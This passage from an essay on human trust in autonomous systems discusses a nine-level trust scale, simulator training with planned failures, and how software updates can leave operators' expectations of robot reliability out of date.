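| 3 | Tester | The performance is both acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | Tester | The same, in varied conditions that include possible causes of error |
| 5 | Operator | The same, in a simulated environment |
| 6 | Operator | The same, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Operator | The same, in an operational environment |
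| 8 | Operator | The same, in varied conditions that include known causes of error |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | The same, in the same range of conditions |

An operator's approval in simulation therefore takes a system only to level 5. The evacuation experiments support this limit, because people behaved very differently in the virtual building and the real one.

The trust scale is less helpful on calibration. Each level depends on whether people find the system acceptable and understandable, and a system could reach a high level because everyone overestimates it. Hobbs and colleagues partly address this by comparing the trust scale with the scale for technological maturity. They call high trust in immature technology over-confidence, and low trust in mature technology under-confidence. But both scales describe the system as a whole. A spacecraft that docks well in sunlight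 and badly in shadow could get a middling score on each. The matching scores would then hide too much trust in shadow and too little in sunlight, which is the same problem as with the operator who expects 78 per cent in every kind of weather.

The order of the levels is also odd. By level 4, testers must have seen conditions that could cause errors, but operators don't have to see them until level 8, after they have accepted the system in its operational environment. Simulation is the safest place for an operator to see a docking go wrong, so it would make more sense to require this at level 5 and check at level 8 that what they learned still holds with real equipment. The authors expect the criteria to need more research, and they could test this change.

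Some missions have instead built trust gradually through experience with the real system. Hobbs and colleagues describe how operators of AEGIS, a system that plans scientific observations, at first let it carry out only some of the steps, then added more as they gained confidence. When the European Space Agency tested an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, the operators began to give it more complex tasks after it had performed as expected for several days. However, several good days in a desert are still weak evidence about a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

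### Which failures to practise

The best argument for simulator training is that it can show people failures that would be too dangerous to stage. An operator can watch the robot fail in fog twenty times without damaging anything. But the training can do harm if the simulator leaves the failure out. Suppose fog doesn't affect the simulated camera, so the simulated robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time in all weather. An attentive trainee will learn to expect 95 per cent in fog, when the real rate is 60 per cent. An untrained operator who guessed 78 per cent would be closer to the truth, and more practice in the simulator would only make the trainee more confident in the wrong figure.

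Even if training includes fog, trainees who meet it only a few times may never see the robot fail in it. About 22 per cent of trainees who practise three foggy runs will see the robot succeed in all three. If a fault occurs once in 100 runs, about two-thirds of trainees will not see it in 40 practice runs. Trainers therefore need to plan failures into the practice runs.

Planned failures are more common in training than in reality, which can mislead trainees. Michigan's researchers exaggerate dangerous driving in their simulations and then correct for it with weights, but trainees have no such correction unless someone provides it. If a rare fault appears in a quarter of practice runs, they may conclude that the robot is hopeless and stop using it. This is a real danger because, as Hobbs and colleagues report, people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect and then quickly lose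 trust after any error. Trainers should say how often each failure happens outside the simulator and include enough ordinary runs for trainees to see the difference.

Telling people a machine's limits in advance takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably isn't enough. The users in the 1994 study had more accurate beliefs but hardly changed their behaviour, and some people in the smoky corridor stayed with a robot even though a researcher had told them it was broken. Trainees need to practise deciding whether to rely on the machine, preferably with the workload and distractions of the real job, since busy operators may rely on a machine they don't trust.

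Software updates can also make good training obsolete. Suppose an update raises the robot's success rate in fog from 60 to 90 per cent. An operator who still takes over in fog, and succeeds 85 per cent of the time by hand, now does slightly worse than the robot would alone. If another update lowers the success rate in clear air from 95 to 80 per cent, the operator will go on trusting the robot where it has become unreliable. Retraining after each important update would help in both cases, as long as the developers know what has changed. When Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after an update, a simulator that did not reproduce the fault could not have warned anyone. Operators also need prompt reports of real-world failures, and the simulator has to reproduce those failures before it can help teach people about them.
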